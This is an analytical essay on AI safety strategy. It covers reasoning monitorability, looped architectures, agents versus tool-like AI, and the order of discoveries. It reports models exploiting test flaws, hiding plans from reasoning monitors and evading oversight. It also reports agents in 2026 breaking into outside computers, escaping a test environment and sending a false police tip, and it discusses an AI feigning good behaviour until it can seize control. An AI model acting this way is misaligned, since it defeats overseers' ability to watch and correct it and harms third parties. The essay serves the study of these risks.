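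A model that writes a note discards most of what it had calculated, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the list of numbers behind it may have thousands of entries. Looping also lets a small network do the work of a deeper one. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a twofold to tenfold reduction. If effective computing power grows about tenfold a year and the reduction carries over to the largest models, a developer who refused to use loops would fall between four months and a year behind.

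In return, the developer gets a chance to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. A second AI system, called a monitor, reads the model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In December 2025 OpenAI said monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

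Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. A model may write its reasoning down because it can't do the task otherwise, or only out of habit. The first is a much better safeguard, because further training could remove a habit. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require enough planning that the model would have to write it down. But some dangerous acts need little thought, and written reasoning is generally an incomplete and sometimes misleading record of how a model reached its answer.

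### What developers should weigh

The 2025 paper has about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want developers to build standard tests of monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Developers would publish the results in each model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. They would also weigh the results with other evidence when deciding whether to train or release a model, so readable reasoning would not be an absolute requirement.

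Korbak and colleagues describe three such decisions. A company might decide whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning nobody can read. If monitorability got worse during training, the company might return to an earlier saved version of the model. It might also accept slightly worse monitorability in return for much better alignment, for example from process supervision, in which developers reward a model for its individual steps as well as its answer.

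Process supervision is the difficult case because a model rewarded for steps that look good may learn to write such steps even when its plan is bad. A model rewarded only for its answers has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company has tried to train its reasoning models this way since the first one, o1-preview. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from customers mainly to protect it from pressure to tidy it up, though its own researchers could still read it.

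Laboratories have made some commitments along these lines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends architectures that need written reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by examining a network's internals. Both recommendations are qualified by "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them, so a company could use loops to save money and still claim to have followed the advice. OpenAI made a firmer promise in March 2026, when Korbak, Carroll and Baker described an "ongoing commitment" not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

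The readability proposal could easily break that rule. If the ten researchers reward a model for steps that seem clear and honest, they may get more convincing steps without more honest ones. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which encourages a model to keep information in its written reasoning that helps a reader predict what it will do. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it or pushed them to evade a monitor. It also improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks for models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

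These results suggest that the team's goal is achievable. The team would still need a test that the model had never trained against, since a model could learn to satisfy one particular reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers one that takes little effort to run, which involves prompting any capable language model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow the steps) and coverage (whether the steps contain everything needed to reach the answer). A model might score well on both while leaving out a motive unrelated to the answer, so the team should also plant some misbehaviour and see whether readers find it.

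### Astra and the measurements of 2026

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, the model that later did so well on ARC-AGI-3. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as saying that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

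If GPT-4 were the imaginary network with 100 layers, Astra could do at most 200 steps between notes. A calculation of 1,000 steps would still need at least four notes, down from nine. By this measure, Astra is a long way from reasoning entirely in neuralese. But TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", and says Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it tried to evade oversight. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

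Training, as well as architecture, can affect how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was fairly reassuring about controllability, a model's ability to shape what it writes in its reasoning. A model that cannot do this well will have difficulty hiding a plan. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. It also found that models with better pretraining or certain architectures can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

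Pachocki adds that a modern agent's reasoning is mixed up with messages to people and other AI systems and with commands to software. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer leave the reasoning entirely unsupervised.

The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that as perplexity improves, models can consistently do more without writing their reasoning down. The best objection to making sacrifices for readable reasoning is therefore that the benefit will shrink whatever a developer does about loops. A company could give up half its computing power to keep its models' reasoning readable and find that the next generation no longer needs to write much.

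The objection is a good reason not to rely on written reasoning as the only safeguard, but a weaker reason to adopt loops. Better pretraining improves a model at almost everything, and more unwritten reasoning is a side effect. A change that raised general ability by two points and unwritten reasoning by ten would be a much worse tradeoff than one that raised both by ten. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to make this comparison for new methods. It also asks them to report each advanced model's opaque serial depth (roughly the longest chain of dependent steps the model can complete without writing anything) and to let outsiders verify the figure.

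Outsiders currently have less information to work with. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that companies could reasonably publish, such as how natural the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

### A large model alone or a smaller one inside a visible structure

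A developer who wants a more capable system can train a larger model or build better software around a smaller one. Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier is reliable. A large model could read the whole file and give a verdict. Alternatively, a program could ask a smaller model to list the relevant questions, answer each from a named document, look for contradictions and write a verdict based on the answers. A person could read the output of each stage, correct one stage without changing the others, or stop the process before the end.

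Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, argued in his 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the second design is safer at the same level of capability. One of his reasons is that a system made of smaller models reaches that level with weaker parts. Christiano particularly worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other aim. He thinks deceptive alignment is less likely if developers train simpler models and people design the connections between them.

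The system may also be less prone to reward hacking, which means cheating to meet a measurable target. An agent like AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, takes steps that the model predicts people would approve of, so nobody has to define such a target for the whole job. Finally, breaking a job into parts that people understand makes it easier to see what the system is doing and gives them more places to intervene.

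However, a structure with many steps has drawbacks. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. A checker that catches and fixes nine out of ten errors would raise this to 98%, but each check takes time and money. The structure can also become obsolete if a later model does the whole job better without it, as Sutton's bitter lesson suggests.

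Software around a model can still improve its performance a great deal, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra could keep its reasoning between moves. This supports the idea that better software can sometimes replace a larger model. But Christiano's safety argument depends on dividing the work into steps that people can understand, and preserving a model's reasoning doesn't do that.

The most serious objection is that developers can train the whole agent by reinforcement learning on long tasks, rewarding it for the final result. This may work better than having people design every step. The agent would still be a language model surrounded by software, but training would have shaped how it divides up the work, perhaps in ways people can't follow. Events since 2023 support the objection. Reinforcement learning now uses a large share of training compute. Christiano thought agents might reach human-level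 usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking, but by 2025 Korbak and colleagues could already cite models that had exploited flaws in their reward functions.

Agents might also stop communicating in words. Redwood Research warns that copies of a model could exchange internal numbers directly or store shared memories in that form. A diagram of the system would still show separate parts, but nobody could read what passed between them.

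Christiano's claim about equal capability remains plausible, but better agents also attract investment and bring powerful AI closer, so the claim is not enough reason for a safety-minded researcher to build them. Christiano was ambivalent about the overall effect and advised against working on agents as a way to improve safety.

Part of Christiano's uncertainty was about timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents, so he expected more investment in agents to produce easy improvements. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding AI up by a day in this way would slow it down by half a day later, when AI was more powerful and each day of safety work was worth about twice as much. On those numbers, the gain and loss cancel out. Measured in early days of safety work, there is a net gain of 0.8 days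 if the later slowdown is 0.9 days, the top of the range he found reasonable, and a net loss of one day if there is no slowdown. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so there are probably fewer neglected improvements and the later slowdown is probably smaller.

The team with the memory proposal faces a version of this choice. Its agent could store lasting lessons as sentences or short rules, as changes to the network's parameters, or as lists of numbers that only the network can use. Written lessons would be slower to use, and some skills are hard to put into words. But people could read a written lesson and delete it if it was wrong. The system would also be easier to retest after each change, because the team would know what had changed.

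### AI services instead of general agents

Readable reasoning and visible steps both make an agent easier to supervise. A more radical option is to build tools instead of agents. A tool does a bounded job, such as translating a contract or predicting how a protein folds, and then stops. An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI could become extremely capable without anyone building a single general agent. He calls this alternative comprehensive AI services. One system would translate, another would design engines and another would test the designs. People who needed a new service would use one that develops new services. Together, these services could do everything a general intelligence could, and agents would be one kind of product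 among many.

Drexler's model also changes what recursive self-improvement would look like. AI tools would automate parts of AI research, and each improvement would lead to better tools, but no system would need to rewrite itself or have its own goals for the process. People could set the goals and inspect the results. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that might become superhuman. A superhuman translator would still only translate, even though it would need to know a great deal about the world.

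Drexler acknowledges that the services bring their own dangers. They could help malicious people, and a company with excellent services for developing AI could use them to build a dangerous general agent. He also recognises that a collection of services might begin to act like an agent, and says the conditions for avoiding this need more study.

OpenAI and its rivals have since trained general models and sold the same model to translators, programmers and scientists, rather than building a separate system for each service. Anthropic likewise used Claude, its general model, when it began to automate its research. Drexler's description fits how people use these models better than how companies build them, because customers usually still ask for a particular piece of work.

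### How Scientist AI is meant to work

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Its two main parts are a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both have to track the uncertainty in their outputs.

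Suppose the question is whether an office agent should install a free software package. The world model begins by looking for explanations of what is known about the package. Many people use it and it is described as safe on its website, but its author changed last week. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like this, so it might repeat the website's claim. Scientist AI would treat the claim as something somebody wrote and look for explanations of why they wrote it. One theory is that the package is ordinary and the claim is honest, and another is that a criminal has taken over the package.

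The world model then gives each theory a probability, depending on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Say it gives 90% to the innocent theory and 10% to the criminal one. The inference machine next works out the chance of harm under each theory, perhaps 0.1% if the package is ordinary and 60% if a criminal controls it. Finally, it averages the answers:

(0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 60%) ≈ 6.1%.

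A system that considered only the most likely theory would have reported a risk of 0.1%. A company that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would let the agent proceed based on that estimate, but stop it based on the higher one.

Like AIXI, Scientist AI estimates probabilities, but AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Scientist AI stops at the estimates, and its training should not reward it for the effects of its answers. The safety argument is that an AI system that isn't trying to bring about any particular outcome has no reason to lie, resist being switched off or gain power.

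Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to help people do science and to act as a guardrail for AI agents, checking proposed actions as in the example. For installations like this one, the guardrail would refuse the company's staff about 94 harmless installations for every six harmful ones it prevented. Working through several theories also takes more computing power than making one guess. A guardrail for a very capable agent would have to understand the agent's plans, which might be hard to do without being nearly as capable.

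No computer can consider every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. The approximation might be worst in unusual situations, and a hostile agent would have reason to look for those. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accuracy could then learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts, which would look very much like pursuing a goal. Trainers could reduce this risk by scoring the system only on forecasts that nobody saw before the event.

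### Aguirre's triple combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a simpler test for which systems to avoid, based on a definition of AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. This definition is more demanding than most because it includes autonomy and requires performance at or above the best human level.

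Aguirre thinks this combination of properties makes people so effective, and that AI with all three could replace people entirely. An AI system that lacks one still depends on people for something. Most of the examples below come from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay on the Keep The Future Human website.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
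| Auction-bidding program | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, the Go program | No | No | Yes |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| AGI in Aguirre's sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. Those with two are more useful but riskier and need much more careful management. He would not build a system with high levels of all three until people know how to do it safely, and he would hold anyone who developed one strictly liable for any harm it caused.

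People could combine several tools into a system that was general and capable as a whole, as long as they could monitor how the parts worked together. Any autonomous part would need a guarantee of limits on what it could do. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the number, such as engineers give for aircraft.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI. He argues that tools could still provide most of the benefits, and that people could build AGI later if they learned to make it safe. This argument is reasonable if the delay is short or the danger is large, but it offers less to people with diseases that AGI might have cured in time.

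### Whether tools stay tools

The usual reply to Drexler, Bengio and Aguirre is that users want agents. If a tool makes fifty suggestions and each takes a person ten minutes to check and carry out, the person has more than eight hours of work, which an agent could do overnight. Acting can also improve an AI system's thinking, because an agent can run an experiment or look up a missing fact before it answers.

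It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. A simple program can query an oracle for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. AutoGPT did roughly this with OpenAI's models in 2023, and it attracted a lot of attention before it worked reliably, which shows how keen people were to try it. Someone could do the same with Scientist AI. The program would supply the goal, and the system's honest predictions would make the resulting agent more effective.

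The market of 2026 mostly supports this reply and counts against Drexler's claim that general agents "offer no compelling value." Pachocki describes today's reasoning models as a rapidly growing part of the economy that can operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Agents on sale can translate a large software project from one programming language to another with little supervision. They are general and very capable at mathematics and programming, so greater autonomy and more reliable work in other fields would bring them close to the combination Aguirre wants to avoid.

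Agents are popular, but the warnings about them may still be right. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment run by another company and hacked several firms. These incidents show that giving an agent a limited task doesn't reliably limit what it does. In the Hugging Face case, according to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope. Some of the agents were internal or test systems, so the incidents don't show how often agents sold to customers will misbehave.

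A company can also make an agent less autonomous without training a new model, because much of the agent's autonomy comes from the software around the model. For example, the company can let the agent draft payments but not send them, or read a server's files but not change them. These limits slow the agent somewhat, and a customer in a hurry may switch them off. A guardrail like Scientist AI is useful even if everyone wants agents, because its purpose is to check them.

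The memory proposal looks riskier when judged by Aguirre's test than when judged as a way to fill a gap in GPT-5's abilities. An agent that learns from its own mistakes needs less correction from people, so it can work independently for longer, and it can adapt to jobs its developers never considered. The method would add autonomy and generality to models that are already very capable. The team could limit this by keeping the agent's lessons within one field, such as bookkeeping, and requiring a person to approve each lesson before the agent can use it elsewhere. These limits would make the method less useful to an office and much less useful to a company automating its AI research.

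## Deciding which discoveries should come first

A team that develops a memory method that lets AI agents keep learning could publish it and then work out how to limit what an agent learns, or it could work out the limits first. The world would end up with both discoveries either way, but if the method came first, other people could build such agents before anyone knew how to restrain them. Differential technological development means trying to influence the order of discoveries so that the protective ones come first.

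### From Bostrom to Sandbrink and colleagues

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper about how humanity might become extinct. He doubted that bans could hold back a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast technologies developed and perhaps their order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come before new biological weapons. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. Nielsen notes that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar, and that public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban.

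Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. In 2002 he was worried about nanotechnology, especially tiny machines that copy themselves. He argued that superintelligence should come first because it could help people defend against such machines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would call work on it protective.

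In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", in which wisdom and the understanding of risks advance faster than technological power. Their version covers the neuroscience proposal, which would produce knowledge about motives rather than a device.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapts Bostrom's idea for governments and research funders. It follows the example of climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies ahead of polluting ones. Sandbrink and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three ways another technology can reduce the risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, a defensive technology protects people without modifying it, and a substitute provides similar benefits at less risk.

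An AI agent that can break into computers is a risk-increasing technology. Training that keeps the agent within its assigned task would be a safety technology. Repairing the software it might attack is defensive, and AI has already drafted many such repairs for the Linux kernel. A tool that reports flaws to an engineer but cannot run commands would be a substitute for the agent. Aguirre proposes a much broader substitution of trustworthy tools for autonomous general AI. Bengio's Scientist AI is another attempt at a substitute, and Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio's new research has shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". But a substitute reduces risk only if people use it instead of the dangerous technology, and customers have so far preferred agents.

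The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called its approach a "responsible innovation principle". By the end of 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had softened this to a "consideration", one perspective that can suggest policies to examine more broadly. They say that using it requires some ability to predict a technology's effects and to influence when it arrives, and that both are sometimes possible.

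### Why order matters if everyone discovers everything anyway

*Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, raises the worry that trying to steer development is futile because people will eventually build any feasible technology. Even if they will, how long a danger exists without a safeguard can still vary. Suppose a dangerous discovery arrives in 2030 and its safeguard in 2033, and each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over those three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the same two discoveries arrive in the opposite order, with the safeguard in 2030 and the dangerous one in 2033, there are no unprotected years.

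Slowing all research equally doesn't have this effect. If everything took twice as long and the yearly risk stayed the same, the gap would last six years and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 26%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds something similar in a model of AI development. A rule that put a ceiling on risk raised the overall chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points when safety research was only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate. The rule slowed development so much that a lower risk each month could add up to a higher total risk over the additional months.

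A safeguard may also be harder to add once a technology is in wide use. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows how to include this in an economic model by letting the chance of fixing a harmful technology fall as its use grows. If a million offices already relied on agents with unreadable memories, persuading them to switch would be much harder than designing readable memories at the start.

How long to delay AI depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates step risk, which humanity runs once when it develops a technology, from state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts. The paper concludes that one more year of delay might reduce total risk, even if other dangerous technologies kept advancing. Delaying for centuries would probably be unwise, because people would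 face the step risks of those other technologies without help from advanced AI.

### Byrnes's case against George

Brain-inspired AI is the subject of an unusually clear dispute about which discoveries should come first. Dileep George co-founded two companies that borrowed ideas from the brain, Numenta and Vicarious, and later worked at Google DeepMind. In May 2024 he gave an interview to The Trajectory, a podcast about the future of intelligence (*Dileep George*, 2024). Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the safety of brain-like AI, wrote a long reply addressed to him.

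Neither George nor Byrnes expects language models to be the right kind of algorithm for human-level AI. George compares these models to airships, which were big and successful until aeroplanes overtook them. Both think the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses largely the same learning algorithm for seeing, moving, speaking and planning. If so, whoever works out that algorithm will have much of what human-level AI needs. George wants to work it out, but Byrnes wants researchers to learn how to give such an AI good motives first. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that "motivation control" is the main thing we need.

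Designers could try to avoid the problem by building AI without motives. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta with George, has written that an intelligent machine has no goals unless its designers add them. Byrnes replies that people will add them because they want AI to invent new science and build factories, and that this work requires an AI that can plan and wants to succeed. Learning also requires motives. For example, people get good at mathematics partly because they want to keep thinking about it.

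Byrnes also doubts that a cortex-like algorithm would become kind on its own. If programmers set every reward to zero in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, it would make random moves forever and wouldn't start helping the ghosts in Pac-Man. Con artists show that ability does not guarantee kindness. Even a pleasant-sounding motive like curiosity can be dangerous. A curious AI might try to take control of its situation so that people couldn't stop giving it interesting things to do.

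According to Byrnes, innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression and to caring for young. Understanding the cortex in more detail would therefore make AI more capable but reveal almost nothing about how to make it care about people. Studying the hypothalamus and brainstem would help researchers understand motives, and Byrnes thinks they already know enough about the brain to make progress.

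George answers that AI will develop gradually, so people can notice problems and adapt. Byrnes agrees that development will be gradual but thinks most of that time will be wasted. Hardly anyone will worry about a new algorithm while it performs worse than language models. Once it performs better and causes obvious problems, people might have a couple of years, or no time at all, before it could escape their control. The industry could quickly redirect the chips, software and engineers it has assembled for language models. An AI with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, like officers planning a coup, so small failures might not precede a large one. Even having many failures to study might not be enough, just as doctors have seen many cases of cancer and still can't cure most of it.

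### George's replies

George told The Trajectory that he did not want to "create a better intelligence that will make humans obsolete". Byrnes calls this a beautiful vision but doubts good intentions could preserve it, because a company that let AI managers act alone would outcompete one that checked every decision.

In an earlier interview, George said he was not too worried about AI wanting to kill people. He argued that knowing we will die is part of what drives us, and that an AI system people can copy does not need that drive. This fairly answers anyone who expects AI to inherit a human fear of death, but it does not address the curious AI, which could seek control without fearing anything. George has also written about the risks of not building AGI. But Byrnes mainly wants George to do the research in a different order. He does not want to prevent AGI forever, and he is unenthusiastic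 about government regulation of large training runs.

George's admiration for the Wright brothers arguably supports Byrnes. The brothers' rivals thought flight depended on powerful engines. George says the brothers learned from watching birds that they should solve control first and that propulsion would then follow. The parallel is imperfect, because an aeroplane that nobody can steer soon crashes, whereas an AI that doesn't care about people might work well enough to sell.

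In February 2026 George became head of AI at the Astera Institute, which has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI over the next decade. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Jed McCaleb (2026) says the brain could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But this leaves out motives, the part Byrnes cares about. Astera's *AI Safety* makes the better argument that some brain-like designs are probably safer than others, and that finding out which could help the whole field avoid the dangerous ones. The drawback is that researchers may have to get quite far with a dangerous design before they recognise it, and Astera favours open science, though it says it considers potential harms before releasing code or results. Astera has also employed Byrnes, so it has backed both lines of work.

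A stronger reply is that researchers may be unable to finish the work on motives without studying the cortex. The hypothalamus cannot contain an innate concept of a stranger who has just lost a job. The cortex has to learn that concept, and a drive to care about strangers has to connect with it. A designer who doesn't know how the cortex stores what it learns may be unable to build that connection. In that case, some research on the cortex would have to come first, though perhaps not enough to build a powerful AI.

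### What would show either of them to be wrong

Researchers could test part of this by building a simple cortex-like learner in a small simulated world, putting it among other agents, and rewarding it for different things, such as novelty or approval. If it became considerate under almost any reward, and stayed considerate when it could get away with behaving badly, Byrnes would be wrong about the need to design motives. His preferred order of research would also fail if work on drives kept stalling for lack of some detail about the cortex.

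George's plan would look much worse if the learner tried to control its surroundings even when the reward seemed harmless. It would look worse still if a brain-inspired system went from obscurity to being the best AI available within months. That evidence would arrive too late to change the order of discoveries, so the small experiments are worth doing early.

The dispute matters less if language models reach human level first, and Byrnes limits his argument to the case where they don't. George once argued that larger text predictors would not lead to AGI because nobody has written down most of how the world works. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute his argument, because the systems that produced them also used reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. But the results make it less likely that the cortex's algorithm will be the first to reach human level.

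The team's neuroscience proposal follows Byrnes's order almost exactly, so it is most valuable if brain-inspired AI still has a real chance of leading to human-level AI and nobody has yet worked out how the cortex works.

### Discoveries that protect and endanger

Byrnes's advice depends on knowing which discovery is protective, and people often disagree about that. Even a missile shield could add to the danger, because a country with a good one has less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike first. Nielsen has heard some people call brain–computer interfaces obviously protective, because they might help us keep up with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because companies or governments might use them to influence our thoughts. Bostrom counted surveillance as protective in 2002, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

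*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one kind of AI disaster might make another more likely. For example, allowing only a few companies to run the most capable AI would make it harder for criminals to misuse that AI but easier for those companies to dominate everyone else. Whether the restriction makes people safer depends on which danger is greater.

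Refrigerators show how hard it is to predict the effects of a substitute. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer for the people who bought refrigerators. CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, but someone classifying technologies at the time would probably have called them a safe substitute.

Nielsen worries that funders who misjudge a technology could create more problems than they solve. He suggests regularly reassessing each line of work and getting independent opinions from people with different backgrounds, and he wonders whether prediction markets could help. A small team could do some of this cheaply by asking an outsider how someone might misuse its results, then asking again halfway through the grant, when there is more to judge.

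### The safety loop

Markets sometimes produce the protective technology without any help. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works well when a danger is immediate and obvious to the customer, but badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who didn't buy the product.

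Companies have more commercial incentive to fix some AI dangers than others. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and the company has a good reason to fix the problem. But the customer gains little from research that might stop a much more capable agent from escaping human control five years from now. Companies will therefore pay for better memory long before they pay as much for limits on what an agent can learn. Similarly, an AI based on the cortex's algorithm could be profitable before anybody understood its motives.

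Even if one company makes its AI safe, another group can still build a dangerous one. Nielsen notes that small teams can often build systems that outperform today's leading ones within a few years. He therefore wants to extend the alignment problem from individual AI systems to society, which should strongly favour protective technology while preserving liberal values. Taxes on risk and better ways to fund public goods might help. Nielsen admits he has made little progress on a solution, and he fears that putting safety absolutely first would harm a society in the long run.

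Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that public and philanthropic research funders could use the approach to set priorities. The ten researchers have an advantage over a company here, because their grant can pay for work that no customer would buy.

### Safety work that needs capable systems

AI companies often argue that they have to build better systems to make progress on alignment. Nielsen thinks they are right about the usual version of the problem, in which researchers try to align a particular system. For example, nobody could study how a model hides a plan in its written reasoning until models wrote out their reasoning. But Nielsen thinks this approach is likely to be destabilising, because it leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

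Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying in September that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard". He said researchers would need new techniques to keep up. This is evidence that safety researchers already have plenty of difficult models to study. A company could also take it as evidence that stronger models reveal problems that weaker ones don't have, but that reading is no better supported. The need to study capable systems is a good reason to build the next one only when researchers can name an important experiment that they can't do with the models they have.

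The readability project would lose very little by using existing models, since they already produce reasoning that is hard to monitor. But research on limits for the memory method needs an agent that keeps learning, so the team would have to build a weak version first and make it stronger only after the limits had worked. Each safeguard would then come before the next increase in capability, though part of the method would have to come first.

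### Critics who would build first or go faster

*Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, by Ben Goertzel, takes the argument for building much further. Goertzel, an AGI developer, once headed research at the Singularity Institute but disagreed on many fundamentals with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AGI could kill everyone. He argues that researchers should build early systems, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and base a theory on what they find, rather than try to settle safety before building AGI. This works only if the early systems are weak enough to be safe and similar enough to later ones for the lessons to carry over. Developers did learn a lot from their misbehaving agents in 2026, but some of those agents had already broken into other people's computers.

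*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) objects to slowing down at all. In its model, large organisations use the latest science to protect people, while small groups can attack only with capabilities that are T years old. If science grows at a rate g each year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

(s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T,

where s and o measure how readily science produces protective and offensive capabilities. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year multiplies s ÷ o by 1.22, and growth of 4% multiplies it by 1.48. Faster science is therefore safer, even if most discoveries are offensive, because attackers fall further behind.

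AI could weaken this effect by giving small groups some of the capabilities they lack. If it gave them half, the multipliers would fall to 1.10 and 1.19. The model also omits the danger of a leading developer losing control of its own system, which is the main worry in Byrnes's argument. And it takes s and o as given, although differential technological development aims to change them. Even if AI gave attackers no help, doubling growth from 2% to 4% would improve the ratio by only 21%, so raising s ÷ o by a quarter would improve it more.

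## Estimating what a project adds to safety and to capability

A single project can produce both a protective discovery and a dangerous one. If the ten researchers learn how to keep a model's reasoning clear, people will more easily catch the model misbehaving, but the model may also get better at long tasks. The team can't make one discovery before the other, so it has to estimate how much the project would help safety, how much sooner it would bring human-level AI, and what would happen without it.

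### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented units. Suppose the field of AI safety gains r units of useful knowledge a year. A project adds S units and brings human-level AI forward by t years, which leaves the field t fewer years to prepare. The net gain in safety knowledge when human-level AI arrives is

S − r × t.

With S = 2 and r = 10, the project breaks even at t = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If it brings human-level AI forward by 0.1 years, the field ends up one unit ahead, and at 0.3 years it ends up one unit behind. Acceleration does more harm when safety research is progressing faster. If the field gained 20 units a year, each week lost would mean twice as much lost safety progress, and the project would break even at about five weeks.

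### Results that others would have found anyway

A project's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose human-level AI is five years away, and the project's only contribution to safety is a finding that another group would have made six months later. The field will have that finding when human-level AI arrives whether or not the team does the project, so S falls from 2 to zero. Doing the project still has some value because it frees the other group to work on something else, but even a small acceleration could now make the project harmful.

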